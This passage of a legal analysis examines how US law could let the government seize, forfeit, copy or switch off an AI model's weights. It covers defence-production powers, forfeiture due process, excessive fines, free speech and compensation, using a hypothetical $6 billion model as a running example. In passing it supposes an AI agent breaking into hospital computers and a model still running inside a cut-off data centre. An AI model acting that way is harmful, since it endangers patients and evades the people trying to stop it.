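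The nearest historical parallel to vesting a model dates from the First World War, when American officials confiscated thousands of German chemical patents under the Trading with the Enemy Act and sold them cheaply to a foundation that licensed them to American companies. The Supreme Court upheld the sale in 1926. Like a model, the patents were valuable because they contained technical knowledge that others could use. But patents are published, whereas a government that wanted a foreign laboratory's secret weights would first need to obtain a copy.

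### Making a company serve the government

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President require American companies to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before other orders. The President can also allocate materials, services and facilities, which might include computing capacity. Most of the Act lapses unless Congress renews it. Congress let the Act's power to requisition property expire in 1953, so the Act can give the government priority in using a model without giving it the weights.

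In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Instead of carrying out the threat, the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. Judge Rita Lin struck down the designation in August, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record of its reasons "slim". The ruling concerned the blacklisting, and no court is known to have decided whether the Act could have forced Anthropic to supply its models on the Pentagon's terms.

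The answer might depend on what the Pentagon asked for. The regulations under the Act let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't accept its usual terms of sale, or if the order is for something it doesn't supply. Anthropic could argue that its limits on use are among those terms. The government would reply that it wanted the same model everyone else was buying, and that a supplier should not be able to choose which military purposes it serves. That reply has some force if the limits exist only in the contract, but much less if Anthropic would have to retrain the model to remove them, because the government would then be ordering a product that doesn't exist. Even if the government won, it would depend on engineers who could resign.

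### Closing the network

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 is sometimes called an internet kill switch. If the President proclaims a war or a threat of war, subsection (d) allows the government to close "any facility or station for wire communication", or to take control of it and pay the owner. President Franklin Roosevelt used section 706 in the Second World War, but no President has used it to shut down the internet.

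The cables and network equipment that connect a data centre to its users are fairly clearly facilities for wire communication. The chips that run a model are harder to classify that way, because they compute answers rather than carry messages. The government could probably cut off the data centre without showing that the chips qualify, and customers would immediately lose access to the model. But this would also disconnect everything else in the building, which could include a hospital's records or a bank's payment system, and the model could keep running inside. Section 706 is therefore a very crude way to stop one model, and it is unavailable when the danger has nothing to do with war.

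### Acting without a statute

A President who found these statutes too narrow might claim power directly from the Constitution. President Harry Truman tried this in April 1952, when a strike threatened steel production during the Korean War. He ordered his Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The requisition power in the Defense Production Act was still in force, but the government considered it too slow. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Truman had no authority to take the mills.

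Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the Court held that the President's power must come from a statute or the Constitution, and that neither allowed this seizure. Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. Jackson thought presidential power was strongest when Congress has authorised an action and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. In 1947 Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize plants in labour disputes, which counted heavily against Truman. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), by contrast, the Court upheld orders on frozen Iranian assets largely because the emergency-powers statute authorised them.

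A President who seized an AI laboratory without a statute would probably lose in court for the same reasons Truman did. Congress has let the general requisition power lapse and has not replaced it with one for AI. But Congress has not debated and rejected such a power as clearly as it did in 1947, so the government would have a slightly better argument than Truman. A court might also defer more to the President if the danger came from abroad.

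But winning in court may not give the laboratory back what it had. The steel companies recovered their mills about eight weeks after Truman's order, and the mills could make steel as before. If the government seized a laboratory's servers, its technicians could copy the weights on the first day. The laboratory would get its servers back after a ruling like *Youngstown*, but it would have to trust the government to delete every copy.

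## What process is owed to owners when property is seized?

Most owners of seized property wait much longer for a ruling than the steel companies did in 1952. The US Constitution forbids the federal and state governments to take property "without due process of law". Much of the argument over forfeiture is about when due process requires the government to warn an owner, and how soon a judge must hear the owner's side.

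### Notice before a seizure

In *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing Co.* (1974), police in Puerto Rico found marijuana on a yacht that a leasing company had rented to two local residents. Two months later they seized it without telling the company, which found out only when it tried to repossess the yacht for unpaid rent. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the seizure. It reasoned that the seizure gave Puerto Rico jurisdiction over the yacht and prevented further illegal use, and that a warning would have given someone the chance to move, hide or destroy it. The Court also relied on the case having been started by public officials rather than by a private party with something to gain.

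Land and buildings get more protection than movable property. In *United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property* (1993), federal prosecutors sought forfeiture of a house in Hawaii more than four years after police had found drugs there and the owner had pleaded guilty. They got a seizure warrant without telling him and began collecting his tenants' rent. The Court weighed the owner's interest, the risk of error and the government's need for secrecy, which was weaker because a house cannot be moved. It held by five votes to four that he should have had notice and a hearing before the seizure. The government can skip the hearing only if it shows that lesser measures, such as a restraining order, would not prevent the property's sale, destruction or continued unlawful use.

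### Innocent owners and slow hearings

Tina Bennis's husband had sex with a prostitute in a car the couple owned jointly. She knew nothing about it, but a Michigan court ordered the car forfeited as a public nuisance. In *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that due process does not entitle an innocent owner to a defence. The innocent-owner defence in CAFRA, the 2000 reform act, is therefore only statutory, and Congress could repeal it.

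In February 2019, Alabama police seized cars belonging to Halima Culley and Lena Sutton after arresting the drivers, Culley's son and Sutton's friend, on drug charges. The state filed forfeiture cases within two weeks, but Sutton waited 14 months to get her car back and Culley waited 20. They argued that a judge should have held an early hearing on whether the police could keep the cars in the meantime. In *Culley v. Marshall* (2024), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that owners are entitled to a timely forfeiture hearing but not to a separate earlier one. The majority noted that both women had let many months pass before asking the state court for judgment.

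Courts decide what counts as timely by weighing four factors from a 1983 case about $8,850 in undeclared cash: the length of the delay, the reason for it, whether the owner pressed for a hearing, and whether the delay harmed the owner's case. The Supreme Court accepted an 18-month wait in that case. But five justices in *Culley*, the three dissenters plus Neil Gorsuch and Clarence Thomas from the majority, doubted whether modern forfeiture practice is fair. An owner could therefore win a future case about something other than an early hearing.

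### The critics' figures

The Institute for Justice's *Policing for Profit* (fourth edition, March 2026), the fullest collection of evidence against civil forfeiture, estimates that American governments have taken at least $82 billion through forfeiture since 2000. Judges decided only 4 per cent of the cases in a large Indiana sample. The institute's *Civil Forfeiture Keeps Raking in Billions of Dollars* (2026) reports that between 62 and 76 per cent of owners lost by default in three states with data. At the Justice Department, 71 per cent of forfeitures that brought in money were administrative.

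Across 24 states, half of cash forfeitures were for less than $1,678, while a lawyer for a simple case costs about $3,300. Most owners who contest a forfeiture do so without a lawyer, and missing a step can end the case. Police in Rochester, New York, seized $8,040 from Cristal Starling, who was saving for a food truck, because they suspected her boyfriend of dealing drugs. She filed a claim with the federal agency but did not know she had to file another in court. The Institute for Justice, which represented her, says the government won by default even though a jury had acquitted the boyfriend. An appeals court revived her claim in 2023.

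Critics also object to where the money goes. Since 1984, federal law enforcement agencies have kept all the proceeds of their forfeitures, and they can pass up to 80 per cent to local police who help. Deposits in the Justice Department's forfeiture fund rose from $27 million in 1985 to $644 million in 1991, according to *Life, Liberty, and the Property*, an article on the *Timbs* case. Some of that growth must have come from the expansion of the drug war over the same period. Still, letting police spend what they seize gives them a reason to put seizing cash ahead of gathering evidence.

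The Institute for Justice campaigns to abolish civil forfeiture, and its figures cover only places that keep usable records. Default rates are also ambiguous, because a drug courier has good reason not to claim seized money. In the Indiana sample, more than 86 per cent of contested cases settled, and the owners usually got back at least half the property's value. Those settlements are harder to explain by the owners' guilt, because the state had little reason to return so much if it could easily have proved its case.

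### The case for civil forfeiture

Caleb Nelson defends forfeiture statutes as constitutional, though he accepts that they "may be unfair and unwise". He writes for originalists, who interpret the Constitution by its original meaning. The phrase "due process of law" is vague, and leading members of the founding generation expected later practice to settle what such phrases meant, which James Madison called liquidating the meaning. Early legislatures passed many forfeiture statutes and courts enforced them against property in civil cases, so Nelson concludes that this practice established that such statutes are constitutional. On his account, the Constitution allows the government to sue the property, require owners to file a claim before a judge gets involved, and do without the protections of a criminal trial. He acknowledges that early judges may have followed custom without thinking about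 the Constitution.

The Institute for Justice replies that early forfeiture was narrow, and that officials very often returned property to owners who could plausibly plead innocence. This research weakens the claim that the founders were comfortable with harsh results. It weakens Nelson's legal argument less, because officials returned the property out of mercy, and owners had no right to that mercy.

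The Justice Department defends forfeiture as a way to deprive criminals of their profits and tools, deter crime and compensate victims. Its best example is probably the fraud run by the financier Bernard Madoff. Jeffry Picower, an investor who had withdrawn billions more than he put in, died in 2009 without being charged, which made criminal forfeiture impossible. His estate gave up $2.2 billion in a civil forfeiture case, and the department paid the money to other investors. A rule requiring the owner's conviction would have blocked that recovery, and it would also block most cases against foreign hackers.

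The department can also point out that the government must pay the legal fees of a claimant who substantially prevails. That helps an owner who can afford to litigate to judgment, but generally not one who settles.

These arguments justify civil forfeiture when the owner is dead, abroad or unknown. They are much weaker when the state takes $1,678 at the roadside from someone it could prosecute. Letting the police keep the proceeds needs a separate defence, since a court can forfeit property without giving them the money. The Institute for Justice says its own peer-reviewed research found no effect on crime after New Mexico abolished both civil forfeiture and the financial incentive.

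### Changes in 2026

The Fifth Amendment Integrity Restoration Act, or FAIR Act, would make the largest change to federal law. It would end administrative forfeiture, raise the government's burden of proof to clear and convincing evidence, provide lawyers for owners who cannot afford them, and send the proceeds to the Treasury's general fund. The House Judiciary Committee approved a version 26–0 in June 2023, but no version is known to have become law. States have also moved slowly. Reason's *Colorado becomes second state to create right to an attorney* (2026) reports that Colorado is the second state to guarantee owners a lawyer in forfeiture cases.

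Courts have been more active, particularly on who may contest a forfeiture. In November 2019 a highway patrol officer near Reno stopped Oak Porcelli for tailgating. Officers found $1,106,775 in vacuum-sealed bags, and federal agents seized it as suspected drug money. Porcelli does not appear to have been charged. He said he had saved the money over 15 years in the film industry. When prosecutors sent him written questions about his ownership, he named film companies and gave a bank account number. The judge called his answers evasive and struck his claim, so the government won by default.

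Eleven Ninth Circuit judges unanimously reversed that ruling on 2 June 2026 in *United States v. $1,106,775.00 in United States Currency*. The court accepted that prosecutors may test a claim of ownership, but Porcelli had given them plenty to investigate and they had not followed it up. One question had demanded the address and telephone numbers of every witness to every transaction through which he got the money. The court held that prosecutors cannot use such questions to shift the burden of proof to the owner. In July it sent back a second case, over $204,700, for the same reason. Three of the eleven judges would also have told the trial court in Porcelli's case to decide whether the search was legal, because the government may have no case without the cash as evidence.

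A day before the *Porcelli* ruling, the Second Circuit ruled against two claimants to the Amadea, a yacht that the government said really belonged to Suleiman Kerimov, a Russian under US sanctions. The claimants were another Russian, Eduard Khudainatov, and his company Millemarin, which held the legal title. Millemarin had agreed in September 2021 to sell the yacht for €225 million to a Cayman Islands company less than a week old, and had received the full price by the end of October. The court held that people who hold title for someone else lose nothing when the government takes the property, so they have no standing to object.

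The rule is sensible for nominees, since criminals often put property in other people's names, but here it left no claimant, so the government won by default. Ford and Kutoroff (2026), *Application for an Extension of Time*, written by the claimants' lawyers, says the trial judge found signs that Kerimov's adult relatives, who were not under sanctions, owned the yacht. If they did, the government might have lost at trial. Law360's *Russian Billionaire Takes Yacht Forfeiture Suit To High Court* reports that Khudainatov has asked the Supreme Court to review the case. The Court is not known to have decided whether to hear it.

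The same rule could affect an AI company that puts its weights in a holding company. A holding company that earns royalties from the weights should have standing, because it would lose money if the government took them. A shell company that holds only legal title might not have standing, and the business that runs the model would then need to file its own claim. Each claim must also cover everything the claimant wants back. According to Law360's *2nd Circ. Ruling Shows Procedural Perils Of Civil Forfeiture*, an account holder who claimed only part of the money in an account could not contest the forfeiture of the other $3.69 million.

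### Could agents take a model without warning?

Suppose a developer's model is worth $6 billion and millions of people use it. A sales manager knowingly sets it up to help a client disguise $2 million of drug money, hoping to keep the client's business. Prosecutors say this makes the weights forfeitable.

The government may seize movable property without prior notice, according to the Congressional Research Service's summary of the law. Model weights are personal property and very easy to move. The case for seizing them without notice seems stronger because they are also easy to copy, and a developer who was warned could send a copy elsewhere within minutes.

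But a developer determined to hide a copy could have done so months before any surprise raid. The reasoning in *Good* also points to a lesser measure. A judge could order the cloud company to lock the files without first notifying the developer, then hold a hearing for the developer a few days later. An established company with offices and thousands of staff has much more to lose by defying such an order than an anonymous operator who pays for servers in cryptocurrency. If the possibility of copying alone counted as an emergency, the government could take any digital property without warning, so judges should ask for evidence that this particular owner is likely to hide or spread the weights.

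Continuing harm is a better reason to act before a hearing. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), health inspectors wanted to destroy 47 barrels of poultry that they considered rotten. The Supreme Court held that the city did not have to hold a hearing first, because the owner could sue afterwards if the poultry had been sound. An agent breaking into hospital computers is at least as urgent a threat. However, weights can be stored without deteriorating, so such an emergency would justify switching the model off before a hearing, but not deleting it.

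### The cost of waiting

According to *Yachts russes saisis* (Hessoun, 2026), the government spent $36 million maintaining the Amadea and sold it for 37 per cent less than its pre-war value. Weights cost almost nothing to store, but they lose value as competitors release better models. If the $6 billion model loses half its value each year, its value after *t* months is $6 billion × 2^(−t/12). The table applies this formula to some actual waiting times.

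| Time offline | Where the figure comes from | Value left |
|---|---|---|
| 19 days | The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 | $5.8 billion |
| 30 days | One month | $5.7 billion |
| 185 days | CAFRA's usual time limits for notice, a claim and a complaint, added together | $4.2 billion |
| 20 months | Culley's wait for her car | $1.9 billion |
| 41 months | The Amadea, from seizure to sale | $0.6 billion |

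A month offline would therefore cost about $330 million, and probably more, because some customers would permanently switch to a competitor. The annual halving is only an assumption, but the ordinary timetable would be very expensive at any plausible rate. A developer of this size can easily pay $3,300 for a lawyer, but delay would still pressure it to settle, much as cost pressures the owners in Indiana.

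CAFRA has a quicker procedure that lets an owner ask to have the property back until trial if going without it would cause substantial hardship, "such as preventing the functioning of a business". If the agency does not return it within 15 days, the owner can go to a judge, who should normally rule within another 30 days. The owner must have ties to the community, and the hardship must outweigh the risk that the property will disappear. A judge cannot release property that is likely to be used in further crimes. A developer whose only model is offline would have a much stronger argument than the owner of Rojadirecta, a sports site that was still running at other addresses, and dismissing the sales manager would also help the developer's case.

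The constitutional test helps owners less. Under the fourth factor in the $8,850 case, courts mainly ask whether delay has made it harder for the owner to mount a defense, for example because witnesses have disappeared. A fall in a model's price doesn't make the defense harder. A developer could still argue that six months is a long delay for something with such a short commercial life, but a court would have to extend the precedent to agree.

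### Customers

Most of the model's users have no property interest in it. A subscriber who has paid for the year is an unsecured creditor of the developer, and CAFRA does not treat unsecured creditors as owners. A business that runs a licensed copy on its own servers could contest the seizure of that copy, because it possesses it. A customer that paid to fine-tune the model may own its training data and perhaps the file that records the changes to the weights, but not the original weights.

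The Constitution probably doesn't give subscribers a right to a hearing either. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the government stopped paying for care at a nursing home, which meant many elderly residents might have to move. The Supreme Court held that they had no right to a hearing because the government had acted against the nursing home and affected them only indirectly. Losing access to a chatbot is a much smaller injury than having to leave a nursing home. A judge can still consider the effect on customers when choosing between a seizure and a restraining order, and a hospital that relies on the model could ask to be heard on that choice.

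### When is a forfeiture an excessive fine?

The Eighth Amendment bans "excessive fines". In *Austin v. United States* (1993), the government sought to forfeit a man's mobile home and car-repair shop after he sold two grams of cocaine. The Supreme Court held that a civil forfeiture counts as a fine if it is at least partly a punishment, but set no test for when one is excessive.

The Supreme Court set a test for when a forfeiture is unconstitutional in *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998). Hosep Bajakajian tried to board a flight with $357,144 without declaring it. The money was lawful, and he was taking it abroad to repay a debt. Justice Thomas wrote for a majority of five that a forfeiture is unconstitutional if it is "grossly disproportional" to the gravity of the offence. The Court considered the nature of the crime, which was only a failure to report; the maximum fine of $5,000 under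 the sentencing guidelines; whether Bajakajian was the kind of offender the law was aimed at; and the harm he had caused.

*Timbs v. Indiana* (2019) applied the Excessive Fines Clause to the states. Tyson Timbs had bought a $42,000 Land Rover with money from his father's life insurance and then sold about $400 of heroin to undercover police. The Indiana courts eventually found the forfeiture excessive, and he kept the car.

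Alaska's highest court was tougher on Kenneth Jouppi, a pilot whose passenger brought beer on a flight to a village that had banned alcohol. A judge fined him $1,500 and sentenced him to three days in jail, according to Courthouse News. The state also wanted his $95,000 plane. Riker Danzig's *The U.S. Supreme Court Will Decide How Courts Measure an Excessive Fine* explains that the Alaska court judged the offence by the general harm that illegal alcohol does in rural Alaska, and allowed the forfeiture. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed in July 2026 to hear Jouppi's appeal.

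| Case | Value of the property | Maximum fine | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bajakajian* | $357,144 | $5,000 | 71 | Excessive |
| *Timbs* | About $42,000 | $10,000 | 4 | Excessive |
| *Jouppi* | $95,000 | $10,000 | 9.5 | Allowed, under review |
| The $6 billion model | $6 billion | $4 million | 1,500 | Undecided |

Under the money laundering statute, the maximum fine in the last row is twice the laundered sum. *Timbs* and *Jouppi* show that the ratio alone does not decide a case, since the pilot lost although his offence involved less money, and the heroin seller won although his ratio was smaller. But a court is unlikely to approve a ratio of 1,500 for one manager's crime when nearly all the model's use is lawful. Prosecutors would do best to argue, as Alaska did, that this type of offence is grave, and they could add that a powerful model might do enormous harm. If the Supreme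 Court approves Alaska's approach, that argument will become more persuasive.

Under CAFRA, a judge who finds a forfeiture excessive must reduce or cancel it. If the property is a weight file, the judge might let the developer keep the model and give the government a limited financial interest in it.

The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Excessive Fines Clause protects corporations, although Colorado's highest court held in 2019 that it does. Courts also generally refuse to treat the forfeiture of criminal proceeds as excessive, because offenders have no right to keep them. The clause would therefore give little protection to a company that trained its model on stolen weights, however valuable the model. An order to delete a model might not count as a fine at all, because a fine is a payment to the government, even though the developer would lose as much as if the government had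 taken the model.

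## Do free speech and compensation rules limit the seizure of a model?

A developer at risk of losing its model could also rely on two other parts of the US Constitution. The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, which matters if seizing a model resembles seizing books from a shop. The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. That wouldn't prevent the seizure, but the government might have to pay for the model.

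### Clearing the shelves

In October 1957, police in Kansas City, Missouri, obtained warrants to search a magazine wholesaler and five newsstands for obscene publications. The warrants named no titles, so the officers decided on the spot what looked obscene and seized about 11,000 copies of 280 publications. Two months later, a judge found that 180 of the publications were not obscene. In *Marcus v. Search Warrant* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court held the seizures unconstitutional because the police had taken lawful publications off sale before any judge had examined them.

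Police can still take a single copy as evidence. In *Heller v. New York* (1973), the Court let them seize a film on a judge's warrant, but said that a cinema with no other copy should be able to make one and keep showing the film until a court had heard both sides.

*Fort Wayne Books v. Indiana* (1989) extended this protection to forfeiture. Indiana officials had used a racketeering law to padlock adult bookshops and remove their stock before any trial. The Supreme Court held that probable cause, which is enough to seize most property, does not justify taking books or films out of circulation. A court must first hear both sides and find a violation.

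Free-speech rules limit seizure less after a conviction. Ferris Alexander owned more than a dozen adult shops and cinemas in Minnesota. A jury found four magazines and three videotapes obscene and convicted him of racketeering, and he forfeited his businesses and almost $9 million. The government destroyed the stock, most of which no court had found obscene. In *Alexander v. United States* (1993), the Supreme Court rejected his free-speech claim by five votes to four. The majority held that the forfeiture was not a prior restraint (an order that forbids speech before it happens), because Alexander could open another shop the next day with money unconnected to his crimes. Justice Anthony Kennedy objected in dissent that other booksellers would stop selling lawful books if they could lose everything over seven illegal items.

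If these cases apply to AI, the government could copy a developer's disks for evidence on an ordinary warrant, but would need a hearing before it took every copy out of use. It could still forfeit the model afterwards. The reason for the seizure also matters. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Court let New York close an adult bookshop because of prostitution on the premises, which had nothing to do with the books. Prosecutors can rely on *Arcara* if they allege that a model laundered money, but would have more difficulty if they allege that it wrote extremist pamphlets.

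All of this assumes that seizing a model interferes with speech. A developer could argue that publishing weights is speech, that a model's outputs are speech, or that users have a right to receive those outputs, and each argument would protect something different.

### Publishing weights

Courts first considered whether computer code is speech in disputes about encryption. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a professor challenged export rules that required him to get a licence before publishing his encryption program. A Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him because cryptographers use source code, the version of a program people can read, to express ideas precisely and check one another's work. The panel did not decide whether object code, the version a computer runs, was also protected. The court later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place. In *Junger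 v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit went further and treated all source code as protected, comparing it to a musical score that only musicians can read.

*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned DeCSS, a DVD-copying program. The Second Circuit accepted that programmers can communicate with each other through both source code and object code. It still upheld the ban on distributing DeCSS because the ban targeted what the program did to a DVD.

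The Third Circuit took a narrower view in a case about Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for 3D-printing guns. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give unlicensed people in the state any code that can program a printer to make a gun. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), Judge Cheryl Krause held that the First Amendment can cover code, but that whoever relies on it must show that the particular use of the code expresses something. Purely functional code gets no protection. She rejected a comparison between code and musical scores, because playing music is always expressive, whereas a program can perform a task without communicating anything. She added that an act such as robbing a bank doesn't become speech just because it teaches others how to do it.

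Under Krause's test, a court looks at the technical nature of the code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, the code's purpose, and what it communicates. Defense Distributed lost because its complaint listed file types without explaining any of this, and the company had turned down a chance to add the details. The Third Circuit therefore did not decide whether gun files are speech. In its *Petition and Appendix Volume 1 of 2* (2026), the company asks the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more". The docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) shows that the justices asked New Jersey for a response after the state had declined to file one. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November.

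No court appears to have decided whether model weights are speech. They resemble object code more than source code, since nobody can read billions of numbers and most people download them only to run the model. But some researchers study weights to find out how a model works or to check another team's results. A university that publishes a small model alongside a paper would have a good argument that its weights are speech, even under the Third Circuit's test. The argument would be poor for a company that keeps its weights secret, because it isn't using them to communicate.

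If publishing weights is speech, free speech law mainly protects the developer against an order not to publish. Such an order would be a prior restraint, which courts rarely allow. Free speech law would do little to prevent the seizure of one copy, because the developer could publish from another.

Even then, the developer might have to wait to publish. In an earlier case about the same gun files, the Fifth Circuit refused to let Defense Distributed put them back online while it challenged federal export rules. According to the law-journal article *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), the court reasoned that nobody could recall the files once they were released, but the company could still publish them later if it won. Weights can't be recalled after release either, but the same is true of almost anything published online, so a court that relied on this reasoning alone could hold back any digital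 publication until the end of a trial.

### Outputs and the people who read them

A company with secret weights would do better to argue that the model's outputs are speech. The leading case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself after becoming attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind it. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway said she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at that stage. The company had compared its chatbots to video game characters, but had not explained why words strung together by a language model express anything.

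Conway relied on a question that Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised in a 2024 social media case. Barrett asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice when a platform uses an AI model to remove "hateful" posts and relies on the model to classify what is hateful. The same doubt applies to a chatbot whose makers don't know what it will write next.

Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* (July 2026) notes that the parties settled before any court took the question further. OpenAI now faces the same question in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University. The widow of one victim says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack and argues that the First Amendment does not protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. No later ruling is known to have settled the question.

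Sceptics say that a language model strings words together by probability and means nothing by them. Columbia Journalism Review traces this argument to a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and others. The digital-rights group EFF answers that outputs reflect choices by the people who build and use the model. EFF warns that without any protection, the government could ban chatbots that criticise it. *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons, 2026) also concludes that many outputs are protected speech.

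The sceptics' argument seems strong against the claim that a model itself has a right to speak, but a free-speech challenge doesn't depend on that claim. Character Technologies relied on its users' right to receive the output, and Conway agreed that the company could raise that right on their behalf, much as a beer seller had once challenged a law on behalf of young male customers. She still required the company to show that the output was speech. In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), the free-speech group FIRE objected that she had overlooked some of the people whose rights were at stake.

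Readers' free speech rights do not depend on whether the speaker has such rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver "communist political propaganda" from abroad. The Court did not rely on any rights of the foreign publishers.

If outputs are speech, the developer could use *Fort Wayne Books* to demand a hearing before the government shut down a model that people were using. The argument might still fail, because the bookshops' stock existed before it was seized and a model's answers don't exist until someone asks for them, which makes the model more like a printing press. The developer would reply that taking a newspaper's only press stops the newspaper as effectively as taking the copies.

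Users' free speech rights would protect their access to the model but give them no claim to the weights. The government could override those rights if it had a good enough reason unrelated to what the model writes. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that would bar TikTok from the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it, although 170 million Americans used the app. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, but found the law justified by the risk that China would collect users' data. An order against a model that is breaking into hospital computers would be at least as well justified, and most users could switch to another model.

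### When the government has to pay

Tina Bennis, the innocent co-owner of a forfeited car, also argued that Michigan had taken her half of it without paying. In *Bennis v. Michigan*, the Supreme Court held that the government need not pay for property it has lawfully acquired through a power other than eminent domain, the power to take property for public use. This reasoning is somewhat circular, since it assumes that taking an innocent person's share is lawful, but the majority had already rejected her due process argument.

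An innocent owner can go uncompensated when property loses its value while the government holds it as evidence. In *AmeriSource v. United States* (2008), prosecutors held an innocent wholesaler's prescription drugs, worth about $150,000, as evidence against a customer until the drugs expired. The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in compensation cases against the US government, held that the government owed the wholesaler nothing. A developer whose model became obsolete while held as evidence would have the same problem.

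European human rights law gives innocent owners more protection. In *B.K.M. Lojistik v. Slovenia* (2017), a driver had hidden heroin in a Turkish haulage company's lorry. The European Court of Human Rights found that Slovenia had violated the company's property rights by confiscating the lorry without giving the company a real chance to get it back.

In the United States, the government must pay when it takes lawful property for its own use. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) concerned a federal programme that required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, 47 per cent in one year, to keep prices up. The Supreme Court rejected the government's argument that movable property deserved less protection than land, and held that taking possession of the raisins required payment. The same rule should apply to servers, which are also movable property.

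Weights are a harder case, because the government can copy them and leave the developer with the original. The best precedent is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency secret test data about its pesticides, and the agency planned to publish some of the data and use it when assessing rivals' products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property and that their value comes from keeping them from others. The agency could therefore owe compensation for data that Monsanto had submitted between 1972 and 1978, when a statute promised confidentiality. It owed nothing for data submitted later, because by then Monsanto knew how the agency would use it.

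Patents may have less protection than trade secrets, according to an analysis on Lawfare, a website about law and national security. In 2006 the Federal Circuit held that patent owners cannot bring a constitutional claim when the government infringes their patents. A separate statute lets them sue for payment.

xAI is now testing how far *Monsanto* goes. A Californian law requires AI developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data, and xAI says this takes its trade secrets. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, separates the company's two arguments. One is that California is simply appropriating its property. Hattingh knows of no one who has won on that ground over a trade secret. The other is that the law is a regulatory taking, meaning a rule so burdensome that the government should pay. Courts decide this by weighing the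 three *Penn Central* factors, named after a 1978 case: the economic damage, the character of the government's action, and whether the owner had a reasonable expectation, when it invested, of being free from such a rule.

In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training-data disclosure law while xAI's case against it continues. He found that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reports that he also saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win. xAI's appeal reached the Ninth Circuit on 18 November, and the court had not ruled ten days later, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). A developer could much more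 easily prove that it had lost a secret if the government had copied its weights.

### Three orders against one model

Suppose the $6 billion model from the money laundering example, which loses half its value each year, has secret weights, and a licence for a company to run a comparable model on its own servers costs $300 million a year. The government could forfeit the model for the laundering, copy it for the army to run for a year, or order the developer to switch it off for six months as a safety measure.

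| Order | What the developer loses | Is payment due? | Likely measure of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forfeiture for the laundering | The model | No | None; the developer can only argue that the forfeiture is an excessive fine |
| A copy for the army | Sole control of the weights, though it can keep selling access | Probably | A year's licence fee, $300 million |
| A six-month switch-off | Use of the model | Probably not | The fall in value, about $1.8 billion |

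The Takings Clause applies most clearly when the government acquires something for its own use, so a developer is most likely to be compensated in that case. However, the developer can lose far more from an order under which the government acquires nothing.

A court would base compensation for the army's copy on the owner's loss, not the government's gain, even if the army saved $10 billion by using the model. If the government published the weights, as the agency planned to do with Monsanto's data, the owner could claim the full value of their secrecy.

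Even then, the developer would struggle to recover the full $6 billion. If it could train an equivalent model for $500 million, few buyers would pay $6 billion for the weights alone. Much of that price reflects the developer's customers and reputation, which courts usually leave out of compensation. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), however, the Supreme Court held that the owner of a laundry the army had taken over for more than three years during the Second World War could recover for lost customers as well as rent. A developer could use that case if the government took over its service and shut the developer out.

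A safety order is the hardest of the three to predict. The government has long been able to destroy dangerous property without paying for it. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), Virginia ordered an owner to cut down cedar trees because they carried a disease that killed apple trees nearby, and the Supreme Court held that the state did not have to pay for the cedars. In 1992 the Court added that owners of movable commercial property should expect that new regulation might make it worthless. In 2002 it held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. Six months without a model looks short next to that ban, though a model loses value much faster than land.

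The *Penn Central* factors probably favour the government too. Hattingh argues that a developer in such a new industry cannot reasonably expect to escape regulation, and this argument is stronger when an order prevents serious harm. The developer's case would improve if the evidence of danger was weak, or if the government stopped one company's model and left equally capable rivals running. The developer might then say that the public should share the cost. But if officials had to pay $1.8 billion whenever a precaution proved unnecessary, they might wait too long to act.

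The developer might still be able to claim compensation if the government had no legal power to give the order, as critics said of the June 2026 directive against Anthropic. In 2024, the Federal Circuit allowed landlords to seek compensation for a federal ban on evictions during the pandemic, even though the Supreme Court had found that the health agency had no power to impose the ban.

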